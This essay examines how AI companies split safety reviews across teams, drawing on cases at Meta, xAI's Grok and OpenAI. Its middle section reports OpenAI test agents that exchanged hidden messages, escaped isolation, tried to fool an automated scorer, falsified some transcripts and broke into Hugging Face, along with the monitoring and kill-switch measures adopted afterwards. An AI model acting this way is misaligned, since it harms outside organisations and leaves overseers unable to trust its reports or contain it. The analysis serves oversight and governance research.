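A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general has since raised the more serious possibility that Meta's leaders overruled staff who had seen the danger. Internal messages from the case became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that, according to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots after safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes the state's claim that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its integrity staff's recommendations.

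One of those warnings came in January 2024, when Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic chatbot characters under 18 for adults, according to Finviz. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that, according to the documents, Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. Meta disputes the state's account but has acknowledged mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex*. All these reports describe the same court filing, so they don't corroborate one another.

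Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers and limited teenagers to characters for education and creativity. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that a Meta spokesperson admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps interim. The restrictions show that Meta could have protected teenagers earlier with the technology it already had.

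### Grok and the dangers xAI had listed

In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network. Users could post a request under a stranger's photograph, and Grok often replied with a picture of that person in a tiny bikini or a sexual pose. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

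Those totals are estimates. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, which overstates the estimate's certainty because the group counted pictures that appeared to show children. A separate study by AI Forensics is consistent with the estimates. It examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, Computer Weekly reported.

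xAI had a frontier safety framework throughout. When the trend began, the version in force was the *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) had updated in August, which dealt with two kinds of danger, malicious use and loss of control. xAI published its replacement on 30 December, one day into the period that the Center for Countering Digital Hate later measured, and kept the same two categories.

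xAI doesn't mention sexual images anywhere in the December policy. The nearest thing is its "basic refusal policy", under which Grok should decline requests that show clear criminal intent and could cause severe harm to others. A request to undress a child would surely qualify. But xAI's filters and numerical release limits concerned other matters, mainly biological and chemical weapons and the model's honesty, so Grok could meet every numerical limit while producing abusive pictures.

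xAI also presented Grok's place on X as a safety advantage, because staff could watch how the public used it and respond rapidly. Users had given them plenty to watch. The previous June, a post on X about Grok's treatment of photographs of real women had received more than 27 million views, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation that relied on documents and more than half a dozen former employees.

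Their investigation contains the best evidence of a gap between teams. Safety staff at X struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters typically found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which wouldn't include a picture Grok had just made. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people. In early December, three senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

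But the same investigation describes deliberate choices. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI had originally told staff to skip sexual material when labelling training data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it, but had dropped that advice by the summer. One worker who saw requests to undress people estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. Meanwhile, Musk was championing a new measure of success, the number of seconds users spent talking to the chatbot.

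Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Post's detailed questions. In public, Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that Grok refused to produce anything illegal. He blamed unexpected results on "adversarial hacking" and said the company would fix any such problem immediately. His explanation doesn't fit well with the worker's account, in which users got such pictures simply by asking.

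X held its users responsible, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. This is an ordinary trust-and-safety response, and it is fair but incomplete. X was also publishing images its own chatbot had generated, and suspending the user who requested them doesn't make the chatbot less likely to generate similar images again.

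In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including paying customers. However, Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images of real people on the morning of 15 January. The Post found that Americans could still do so in the separate Grok app.

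Regulators are asking about the release process as well as the pictures. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reported that Ofcom wants to establish, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. An answer would provide independent evidence of whether anyone reviewed the feature before launch, which most cases of this kind lack. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October. The European Commission is investigating whether X broke EU law when it deployed Grok.

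Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued over sexualised images of herself and claims that negligence allowed users to post them, according to PBS News' *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

xAI revised its frontier framework again in June 2026. xAI (2026) now lists four main dangers, which are the four in the EU's code of practice, and still doesn't mention sexual images. One change could help. xAI may evaluate a model again if the way it integrates the model into its systems materially increases risk, and building an image editor into a social network would be a good example. But the rule concerns systemic risk, so a reviewer would first have to decide that sexualised images counted. The Post reported that xAI has also advertised for safety staff, including someone to build tools that detect abuse and protect children. Those employees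 seem more likely than the frontier framework to catch a repeat.

### Would joining the reviews have helped?

If everyone who reviewed these products had read everyone else's findings beforehand, the outcome for GPT-4o might well have been different. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance, so they could have told the expert testers what to look for and helped them turn a vague unease into a specific objection. But the gap was between research and release, and bringing in the biological-weapons team would have added nothing. OpenAI also made a poor decision with the evidence it had, so its promise to block launches over a model's behaviour matters as much as its new tests.

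Sharing findings would probably have changed little at Meta. Several departments had already approved the same rules, and if New Mexico's claims are right, child-safety staff's warnings had reached the top of the company. Meta needed reviewers who would refuse approval, and a rule that made it hard for executives to overrule them on children's safety.

Grok's case involved both poor communication and a bad decision. A named contact at xAI would have let X's safety staff report the problem faster, and each day's delay meant an estimated 2,100 more sexualised images that appeared to show children. But X's management had heard the warnings before the December launch, and former employees say that xAI had deliberately loosened its limits on sexual material. Better communication might have shortened the episode, but preventing it would have required someone with the power to block the feature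 to act on the warnings.

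## Who reviews a model while the company itself is using it?

The harms from GPT-4o, Meta's chatbots and Grok occurred after release. A model can also cause damage before release, because its developer trains it, tests it and often uses it in-house first. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a routine internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a review tied to release would not have covered it.

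### What the rules cover before release

Trust and safety teams have little reason to review how the company uses its own model. They enforce a usage policy that binds customers, and they look for suspicious accounts, so a model that misbehaves during a researcher's experiment falls outside their job.

It is less clear whether responsible-AI review applies to a model in internal use. Microsoft's 2022 Standard required an Impact Assessment for any AI system before development started, so the rule could have applied to an experimental model. But the form mainly covers intended uses, and a team building a research prototype would probably have had little to write.

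Frontier policies cover models used inside the company, but unevenly. Microsoft tests models during training, and Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, while Google DeepMind times its early-warning tests to a model's first external release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies its fullest requirements during development only to models rated Critical. Its newer Frontier Governance Framework covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

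Some frontier rules apply before release. The bigger weakness is that many of the strongest duties begin when a model is rated. Staff have to test a model before they can rate it, and to find out how dangerous it is, they may switch off some of the safeguards that a high rating would require. Duties that start with the rating therefore give little protection during testing.

### The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

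The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Two models took part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the main one was a research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers. OpenAI's first announcement (2026) called the research model "pre-release", and a week later the company explained that it was an internal prototype.

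OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing high-risk cyber work. That was reasonable, since the test would otherwise have partly measured the filters. But OpenAI also ran the models without two protections against models exceeding their instructions. One was the standing instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds, and the other was "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI could perhaps have kept some of this protection in July, although doing so might also have lowered the scores.

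The test had a problem. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI couldn't simply have deleted every impossible task, because it is hard to find out whether a flaw can be exploited. But someone checking the test beforehand could have asked what a very persistent model would do when it had no honest way to succeed.

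OpenAI did have monitoring. A security tool watched its research systems, and other monitors read models' written reasoning, though mainly when employees used models for coding. Staff received several warnings before anyone stopped the tests:

| Date | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July |
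| 27 June | The security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found an administrator-level compromise | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
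| 19–20 July | The security tool raised another alert, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the break-in ended.

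OpenAI's staff received alarms but seem to have treated them as ordinary security problems. One team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but this more important information didn't reach the people who decided in July whether the tests were safe to resume. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which suggests that neither team was clearly responsible for handling it.

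The 27 June decision is easier to excuse than the 7 July one. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so strange network activity would have looked somewhat normal. By 7 July, responders knew about a serious compromise and had spent less than two days fixing it. Both decisions bear on California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Who investigated afterwards

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's review. OpenAI says the investigation and remedies also went through its established governance processes, which include the Safety Advisory Group. In the technical report, OpenAI describes what the two bodies do but does not give their conclusions. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings.

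The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

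OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would remove much of the incentive if OpenAI is right, but if METR is right, a model with an impossible task would still have reason to attack anything that might reveal how the scorer works.

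The two reports' findings about the agents' records are also hard to reconcile. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of agents' actions changed the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The reports may be describing different records, but the discrepancy is worth resolving because any later investigation depends on those logs.

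METR didn't audit OpenAI's governance. OpenAI defined the dates in scope, and the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were all out of scope, so METR didn't assess why staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions it notes. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgement calls in drafting. METR stands by its findings, and there's no obvious reason to doubt them, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill is in a weak position to criticise its managers.

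According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further by tracing misbehaviour back to the training that encouraged it and checking whether the planned fixes would address the causes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of METR's report blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. If companies won't offer that access, the commenter argued, lawmakers should consider requiring it after sufficiently severe incidents.

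### Tests that went wrong at other companies

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In Anthropic's incidents, three models, one of them internal, breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest incident happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

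The word "misconfigured" suggests that Anthropic's failure was different from OpenAI's. Infosecurity Magazine's headline said that Claude had "escaped" testing, which makes it sound as if the models defeated a working barrier. If someone had set up the barrier incorrectly, much of the responsibility lies with whoever prepared the test, and a second person might have prevented the breach with little effort by checking the settings. A settings check alone wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI, because its models found flaws that nobody had known about.

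Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside firm runs the test. The firm may control the test environment while the developer controls the model and decides which safeguards to remove. Each could reasonably assume that the other is monitoring the agents. They need to agree beforehand on who monitors the agents, who can stop them, and who warns any organisation the agents have attacked. OpenAI now plans to settle these questions for its own incidents, as well as who approves restarting the work. A contract with an outside tester would need similar terms.

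Lawmakers could easily miss these cases too. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires companies to report certain serious events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, that would exempt the attack its sponsors cited. Their draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they may not have had time to revise the text.

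### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but six days later they found and stopped one more version. OpenAI also paused research that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then let individual jobs resume after checking them. In mid-August, many jobs were still waiting for a more secure environment.

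OpenAI's monitoring now extends to training and testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning and can alert staff. In August the monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

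OpenAI has also moved some safeguards to an earlier stage. It plans to test models for misalignment throughout their lifecycle, including those it never releases, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene during training. By November, OpenAI believed it could responsibly train frontier models only without live internet access. IT之家 reports that once employees use a model for everyday work, it may have access to the internet, Slack messages, code and internal systems, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

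The most ambitious change is OpenAI's September proposal to use safety cases earlier, for major training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about whether a system is safe enough to deploy.

What happened in July gives that proposal some support. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that the research model had probed its surroundings more often as training went on, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. The training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. A requirement to explain, before the next stage, why training could safely continue would have given someone a reason to look at those records while there was still time to act.

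The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of what OpenAI thinks a safety case should cover:

- cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating, and penalising models that exploit them
- attacking the company's own test environments to find weaknesses
- keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- monitoring that can alert a person and automatically pause a run

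Those guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Read narrowly, they wouldn't have covered the July test either, because ExploitGym was an evaluation. OpenAI seems to have closed that gap in November with Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case, so a hacking test would need one too.

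Full safety cases were still a goal six weeks earlier, so these approved cases are probably simpler documents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that OpenAI's proposal might not be enough, but would be a huge improvement on current practice if fully carried out.

Control Room also makes it easier to act on an alert. Each job gets an identifier, and the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before producing more output. Once a person or monitor orders a stop, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks the models it covers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this last protection already applied to frontier research and would reach other work within days.

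These measures slow OpenAI down, and it doesn't want to be the only company delayed. In November it argued for common standards by pointing to the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The Greek site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks but said that its decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

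### Is there evidence that the changes work?

The best evidence is OpenAI's response to its next failure, on 20 September, when a model in training got onto the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July the decisive alert had taken 11 days. The September breach was smaller and the timing comes from OpenAI, but staff hadn't staged the event. It also shows that a model could still get past OpenAI's containment two months after the Hugging Face attack.

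OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the attack, so it knew what behaviour the monitoring had to catch. A replay also can't show how staff would have responded. They had received alerts in June and early July, but the tests continued. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule on pausing suspicious activity addresses that weakness more directly than a better detector.

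There is less evidence for Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how many jobs the system has stopped, or how often it stopped one because of a false alarm. The last figure would be especially useful, because researchers who lose work to false alarms will want a less sensitive system. METR's new assignment at OpenAI could provide the first outside evidence on one of the remedies, monitoring training.

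## Is it better to merge the reviews or keep them apart?

Before the Hugging Face attack, one team at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of incident response didn't. A single safety department might have passed the news on. But several departments approved Meta's harmful chatbot rules, so bringing more people into one review doesn't ensure that anyone objects.

A company has roughly three options. It can keep trust and safety, responsible-AI review and frontier-risk governance separate, each with its own hazard list and decisions. It can merge them into one department with one head and one review. Or it can leave the experts in their own teams and connect their work through a common hazard list, a default owner for any hazard that nobody claims, and one release review. None of the research below compares these designs directly, so the arguments rest mostly on interviews,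 experience in other industries and reasoning.

### The case for keeping them apart

The reviews require different kinds of knowledge. Someone who can judge whether an answer would help a person grow a pathogen probably can't also judge whether a chatbot is grooming a teenager. A merged department can employ both specialists, but its head has to decide how many of each to hire and whose warning to believe. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) reports a similar complaint from finance, where the staff who were supposed to challenge risky practices often lacked the expertise to do it.

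Secrecy is another reason to keep the reviews apart. A good test for weapons knowledge contains dangerous questions and sometimes dangerous answers, so a company should limit who can read it. This is a strong argument for restricting the test materials but a much weaker one for restricting the results. A product reviewer may need to know that a model gives meaningful help with chemistry, but not which question revealed it. Sharing only the results is harder when a safeguard, such as a filter for suspicious orders of chemicals, depends on the secret details.

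People also defend separation as a way to keep reviewers independent of product teams. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) shows why that independence matters. The study drew on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. It found that product managers controlled the time and money, and that teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team in delaying a launch.

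Google DeepMind partly separates safety testing from model development by hiding some test prompts from the model's developers. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes these tests, called "assurance evaluations", which staff run on critical safety topics before deciding whether to release a model publicly. Developers have their own tests for improving the model, but they can't tune it to pass the hidden ones.

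All of this supports separating reviewers from product teams, but not from one another, because a merged safety department could be just as independent of the people who want to launch.

A better argument is that independent reviewers can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses a hazard 20% of the time. Two equally good, independent reviewers would both miss it only 4% of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and each misses it half the time, both will miss it 25% of the time, which is worse than one careful reviewer. In this example, the second reviewer helps only if each misses the hazard less than about 45% of the time. A second reviewer also helps less if both rely on the same flawed test report.

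Schuett quotes critics of risk management in finance who made the same point about relaxed reviewers: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett still thinks companies should accept some duplication for catastrophic risks, because a gap there does far more harm than a wasted week. That seems right, provided somebody checks that neither review is a formality.

The last argument is about attention. Anthropic worries that work on rare disasters will lose out to problems that customers complain about every day. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the opposite complaint, which they call the "distraction argument". Its supporters say work on speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms that people, many of them from marginalised groups, already suffer.

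A merged department could neglect either kind of review, depending on who ran it. Ali and colleagues found that companies rewarded work that improved their metrics, and that staff struggled to quantify ethics. A jailbreak success rate is easier to measure than a user's slow withdrawal from friends, so work on the second kind of harm would probably be neglected more. Giving that work a separate budget would help protect it. A merged department could have separate budgets too, but a single head could more easily move the money later.

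### The case for merging

The best argument for merging the reviews comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise in complicated systems. It treats safety as an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the parts work together. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this idea to AI, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. A model, a filter and a payment system can each pass inspection, but the finished product can still hurt someone because of how they interact.

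Leveson also includes management among the things that keep a system safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, quotes her definition, under which people control hazards through "analysis, design and management procedures". A badly drawn boundary between two teams can therefore be a safety defect, much like a badly designed filter. So someone must look at the whole product, but this doesn't require that person to manage everyone who examines the parts.

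Merging could also make better use of shared tools. Weidinger and colleagues found that DeepMind's testing for established harms, such as bias and privacy violations, and for emerging ones, such as help with biological weapons, is "largely a shared enterprise" in its methods, infrastructure and institutions. For example, a system that runs thousands of hostile prompts can test for both hate speech and weapons advice.

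Weidinger and colleagues were Google staff describing their own work, and they had no comparison group, so their paper can't show that this approach caught more hazards. DeepMind also kept its Responsibility and Safety Council separate from its AGI Safety Council at the time. The paper is therefore better evidence for sharing tests than for merging the groups that make decisions.

Trust-and-safety and responsible-AI jobs are becoming more alike. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) notes that many trust-and-safety roles resemble responsible-AI jobs, and that trust and safety is moving from reacting to incidents towards building safety into a product's design. If both teams examine a product before launch, a company has less reason to divide them into one that works before launch and one that works after. Frontier-risk work is harder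 to absorb because much of it concerns what an expert attacker could do with a model, regardless of the product's design.

Merging should reduce duplicated work, but Schuett considers this benefit overstated for a company whose main aim is to reduce risk. A stronger argument for merging is that it gives the work one accountable owner. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) and found that responsible-AI work often went undone because nobody was sure whose role it was. One interviewee said that raising a new concern prompted the question "Whose job is this?" Eleven of the 26 were doing the work outside their official jobs.

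Schuett recommends making a chief risk officer the single point of accountability for risk management. He also advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between executives, or setting up a new risk team just for AI at a large technology company, because either could leave people unsure who is in charge. A merged safety department would fit this advice if it replaced the old teams, but not if the company kept them and added it as another team.

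The disadvantage of one owner is that a chief executive who wants to launch has only one person to persuade. Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, including ordinary employees, internal committees and board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. This is a sensible response to cases like Meta's, where court documents suggest that leaders overrode warnings about children, but it would be too much for every small update.

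Companies can easily ignore reviewers who have no veto. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Merging three teams that can only give advice would not give the combined team a veto.

Merging also has an immediate drawback. One intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Ethics workers relied heavily on personal relationships with engineers, which reorganisations could break. A company that merges its teams could therefore lose some informal contacts that had made up for its poor structure. OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026 carried the same risk, although The Next Web noted that many security organisations have put specialists inside engineering teams and considered it an improvement.

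### What the studies can and can't establish

Rakova and colleagues did their interviews in late 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They recruited participants partly through recommendations from earlier ones, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, so the sample may leave out people with the most serious stories. It may also over-represent people unhappy enough to talk.

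The two studies still support each other, because separate groups of researchers found similar problems several years apart. They are good evidence of how a hazard can end up with no one responsible for it, but they can't show how often this happens or whether merging the reviews would fix it.

In the most recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people doing this work, published up to August 2025. They found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but that staff still often lacked training and support from their organisations. Some of the complaints from 2019 therefore seem out of date, but the one about support still seems to apply.

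The literature review also shows why it is so hard to settle whether companies should merge their reviews. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, want more studies that follow organisations over time. A researcher who observed one company before and after it merged its reviews would learn more about this question than one who conducted another interview study.

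Roytburg and Miller studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by mapping who had written papers together. They used keywords to classify 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety, ethics or mixed, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

That figure probably makes the divide look wider than it is. The researchers' map used the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had work that matched both sets of keywords. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent with a calculation that had only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left the mixed authors out of the 83.1% or assigned each to one side.

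Most of the fields' reported dependence on a few well-connected people comes from the shape of the network. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random. A better sign of a real divide is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

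These are researchers at conferences, not teams at companies, and people can learn from one another without writing a paper together. But companies hire from both fields, so a recruit in biosecurity testing and one in fairness may have few colleagues in common and different ideas of what counts as evidence, and giving them the same boss won't change that quickly.

### How separate experts could share one release review

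A coordinated design tries to keep the specialists while giving someone responsibility for the gaps between them. It could work like this:

1. The product team describes what is new, including the product's abilities, the data it keeps and anything it can do without asking. It does this again whenever one of those changes.
2. Every expert team adds hazards to one list. The frontier-risk team describes a weapons hazard in general terms and keeps the dangerous details in a restricted file.
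3. Each hazard gets one lead owner. Other teams can help, but the lead has to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. If nobody claims a hazard, it goes to the default owner, who stays responsible until another team accepts it.
5. At the release review, any lead can block the launch. An executive who overrules a lead must explain why in writing, and the board gets a copy.

A company could organise this using Schuett's three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and run the product, who are also responsible for managing its risks. The second is experts who help them and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the other two and reports to the board. In the coordinated design, the biologists, responsible-AI reviewers and fraud investigators would mostly belong to the second line.

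Schuett is wary of giving second-line duties to ethics and technical-safety teams because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. A shared list of hazards with named owners would make that responsibility harder to overlook, but the owners would need to accept the responsibility and have time for it.

A hazard can have an owner and still go unaddressed. Schuett points out that the person responsible may lack the expertise, information or time to deal with it. Naming a default owner doesn't solve that problem, and could make it worse if every awkward hazard goes to one overworked employee.

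The release review also needs people who understand one another's evidence. Before the first Gemini release, members of DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn how to interpret the results they were about to receive. Agreeing on limits in advance would help too, because a lead who can't say what result would be too bad will find it difficult to block a launch. Ali and colleagues report that when ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer.

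Many companies use the three-lines model, but there is little proof that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that the model is bureaucratic and gives a false sense of security, and that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. The coordinated design would have this last problem at its first step, when the product team describes its own product.

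Internal audit could catch some of this. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes auditors who would tell the board which risk practices don't work and to whom employees could bring concerns. An auditor could, for example, compare a product team's description with what the product actually does. Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that its value depends on how well the auditors spot bad practices.

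A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), covers what auditors should examine, how much technical access they need, whether to hire them from outside and how often they should check. It leaves the division of work between auditors, safety teams, outside evaluators and the board to future research. A company that adopted the coordinated design today would have to work out much of that division itself.

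### A companion agent under each design

Suppose a company is about to launch a companion agent for adults. The agent talks with its user every day, remembers what it learns, and can spend up to $100 at a time on the user's card without asking. The underlying model passed its frontier-risk tests in the spring, before engineers connected it to online shops.

If the reviews are kept separate, each team keeps to its usual work, and responsible-AI reviewers assess how the intended uses affect people. The table shows who would be responsible for each of six hazards.

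| Hazard | Separate reviews | Merged department | Separate experts with one release review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lonely user comes to depend on the agent and stops seeing friends | Responsible-AI reviewers | Department head | Responsible-AI reviewers |
| The agent talks users into buying things they don't need | **Unowned.** No customer has broken a rule, responsible-AI reviewers leave persuasion to the frontier team, and that team covers only large-scale manipulation | Department head | Default owner, until responsible-AI reviewers accept it |
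| A fake shop hides instructions on its website that make the agent send money | **Reviewed twice.** Trust and safety treats it as fraud, and responsible-AI reviewers as financial harm | Department head | Trust and safety |
| A violent partner reads what the agent remembers about the user | **Reviewed twice.** Trust and safety treats it as stalking, and responsible-AI reviewers as a privacy problem | Department head | Responsible-AI reviewers before launch, then trust and safety |
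| A user orders ingredients for a chemical weapon in small amounts from different shops | **Combination unowned.** The frontier team tested the model without the shops, and trust and safety checks one order at a time | Department head | Frontier-risk team; **reviewed twice** on purpose, with trust and safety checking the orders |
| The user's card fails, so the agent opens a credit account without permission | **Unowned.** The harm is too small for the frontier team, no customer has broken a rule, and nobody intended this use | Department head | Default owner |

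With separate reviews, three of the six hazards have no real owner, two get reviewed twice, and only emotional dependence has exactly one owner. The duplication can help, since a fraud investigator and a privacy reviewer may notice different things about the violent partner. But the company's extra effort goes to hazards that already have owners.

On paper, the merged department is responsible for every hazard. This is an improvement because the board now knows whom to ask about the unauthorised credit account. But the head can't personally examine all six hazards and must delegate them, so the old questions about who is responsible for each one could return inside the department.

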